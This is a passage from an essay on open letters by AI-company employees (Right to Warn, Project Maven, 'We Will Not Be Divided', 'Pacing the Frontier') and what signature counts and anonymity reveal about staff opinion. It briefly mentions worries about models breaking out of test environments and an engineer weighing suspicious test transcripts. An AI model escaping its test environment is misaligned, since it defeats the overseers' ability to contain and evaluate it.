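In June 2024, a few weeks after the public learned about OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI developers published a letter called "A Right to Warn." The Hill reports that six of them chose to remain anonymous. They asked developers to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization;
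- support a culture of open criticism;
- promise not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Four anonymous signers worked at OpenAI at the time. OpenAI had employed 770 people the previous November and was still growing, so the four were at most about half a percent of its staff. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any developer to sign by name. He wrote that he had nothing in particular to warn about at his current or former employers.

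OpenAI's staff may have felt free to support their boss but not to ask for protection from him, and the anonymous signatures fit this explanation. But the two letters may not be comparable, because the 2023 letter went around the whole company, while the organizers of the letter asking for protection may have approached only a few people.

The last request was also controversial. Joshua Achiam, who worked on safety at OpenAI, argued that it would let staff decide for themselves whether to disclose dangerous secrets. He thought this would damage the trust that had let them discuss AI's dangers in public for years. An employee who wanted better protection could have refused to sign for the same reason.

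OpenAI responded that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and Google declined to comment. By the end of October, OpenAI had published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic had made a written commitment on non-disparagement agreements. Both steps met some of the signers' requests, but journalists and senators had also been pressing the companies, so it's hard to say how much the letter contributed.

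### Letters against military contracts

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and several resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract. It also pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but removed this pledge from its website in February 2025.

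A similar dispute began in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted broader permission to use AI companies' models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided," which asked their own leaders to refuse as well. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, and that this "strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). They described their aim as "shared understanding and solidarity" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Granovetter's reasoning applies here to rival companies, since each might refuse if it knew the other would.

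The organizers checked that signers worked at Google or OpenAI but let them stay anonymous. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that about half of the signers had given their names when the letter had just over 450 signatures. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later reported nearly a thousand signatures. Google's parent company had almost 200,000 employees and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so the signers made up about half a percent of the combined staff. Most of those employees don't build AI models, so the share among those who do was probably higher.

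Neither company did what the signers wanted. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. After criticism from employees and a customer boycott, Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. On April 27, Google signed an agreement covering classified work while its researchers were protesting, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

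Nearly 600 Google employees had signed a separate letter against that agreement, and a Google DeepMind researcher later said about a thousand had signed. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Its contract states that the technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts doubted that this wording binds the Pentagon.

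*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports current and former employees' explanations for why they had less influence than in 2018. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Project Maven, pointed to layoffs, which make workers less willing to take risks. She also said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the earlier protest. If she is right, the closures could have reduced the number of signatures without changing anyone's opinion, because people can't respond to signatures they don't see. The DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues hadn't heard of the new letter.

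Google also had more to lose than before by agreeing with the protesters. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had told its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products after Anthropic refused. A company may reject a popular letter because it has too much to lose by agreeing, so a failed letter doesn't necessarily mean that few employees supported it.

### Was "Pacing the Frontier" costly dissent?

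"Pacing the Frontier," a July 2026 letter asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development, had far more signatures than "A Right to Warn." A copy of the list from its first day, July 28, has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By August 2, the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

Most employees who signed probably took little risk. They addressed the government rather than their employers, and didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that two nonprofits organized the letter, but Altman told reporters that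 OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An engineer who signed was therefore publicly agreeing with her bosses. Executives also had a business reason to support a slowdown organized by governments, since it would apply to their rivals too.

Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, or 24 percent, stayed anonymous. Some may have worried about how managers or future employers would react, and others about online harassment. Anonymity is not necessarily a sign that employees fear their own company, because many of these signers were supporting a position their company had endorsed.

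The 70 signers who added public comments on the first day may have taken a larger risk than those who only signed, and their comments are more informative than their signatures. Mowshowitz collected several statements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. A third OpenAI employee was "not in favor of stopping."

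The Decoder points out that the signers disagree with each other. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signers, and said that they didn't want a pause. Jacob Coxon also signed, six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic in protest.

The letter's broad wording allowed it to attract all these people. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, criticized its reference to "emerging risks." He suspected that readers would take the phrase to mean models breaking out of test environments, while many signers meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many people to sign.

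Organizers of a collective letter must choose between a milder request that more employees will sign and a stronger demand that fewer will. Suppose 1,300 employees would sign a request for the option to slow down, and 300 of them would also sign a demand to slow down now. If the organizers publish only the request, nobody learns that 300 employees want to slow down now, but if they publish only the demand, executives may think that the other 1,000 see no problem.

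Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, supported the signers' request a week later in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). In September, the heads of several leading developers called for a slower race. The letter may have made this easier by showing them that their staff would support a slowdown, but some of them had discussed the idea before, and the break-in at Hugging Face gave them another reason.

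### Reading the number of signatures

The letters contained different requests, and some letters were safer to sign than others, so the letter with the most signatures doesn't necessarily represent the strongest opinion.

| Letter | Whom signers asked, and for what | Share of staff | Anonymous | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google, to leave a military program | Thousands of people, a few percent | — | Google let the contract end |
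| For Altman's return, 2023 | OpenAI's board, to resign and reinstate him | 97% | None | Altman returned |
| "A Right to Warn," 2024 | AI developers, to protect critics | At most 0.5% of OpenAI's staff | 6 of 13 | Companies met some requests |
| "We Will Not Be Divided," 2026 | Google and OpenAI, to refuse military demands | About 0.5% | About half | Both companies made deals |
| "Pacing the Frontier," 2026 | US government, to develop tools for a slowdown | Anthropic 9.8%, OpenAI 3.3%, Google 1.9% | 24% | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

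The shares for "Pacing the Frontier" are rough, because they compare the signatures on the first evening with employee numbers from LinkedIn.

If the organizers have checked the signatures, a letter shows the minimum number of people who were willing to sign that text under those conditions, but not that all of them believed it. In 2023, at least 747 people were willing to sign a letter calling for Altman's return, but we don't know how many would have voted for it in a secret ballot.

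The letters are much weaker evidence about the people who didn't sign. About 90 percent of Anthropic's staff had not signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the first evening, although their chief executive had. Hardly any of them can have feared that Anthropic would punish them for agreeing with him. They may have disagreed, disliked the wording, been too busy, or not yet seen the letter. People can have the same reasons for not signing a riskier letter such as "A Right to Warn", so we can't assume that everyone who didn't sign it was afraid, or that they were all satisfied.

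A secret ballot of all staff, held at the same time as a letter, would help distinguish between these explanations. If 10 percent of employees signed and 60 percent voted in favor, many supporters must have had some reason not to sign in public. If 97 percent signed and only 60 percent voted in favor, more than a third of the staff would have signed something they didn't support.

A letter with few signers can also be more informative than one with many. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 described particular events and made specific requests in their letter, so the company could answer point by point. More than a thousand people could sign "Pacing the Frontier" partly because it contained no such details.

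A public letter wouldn't help the engineer with the suspicious transcripts, because the test results are confidential and the launch is three days away. But she can apply the same idea on a smaller scale by privately asking colleagues who have read the transcripts, before the review, whether they would back her if she spoke first. She may need only one to agree, since a single ally made it much easier for Asch's subjects to resist the majority.
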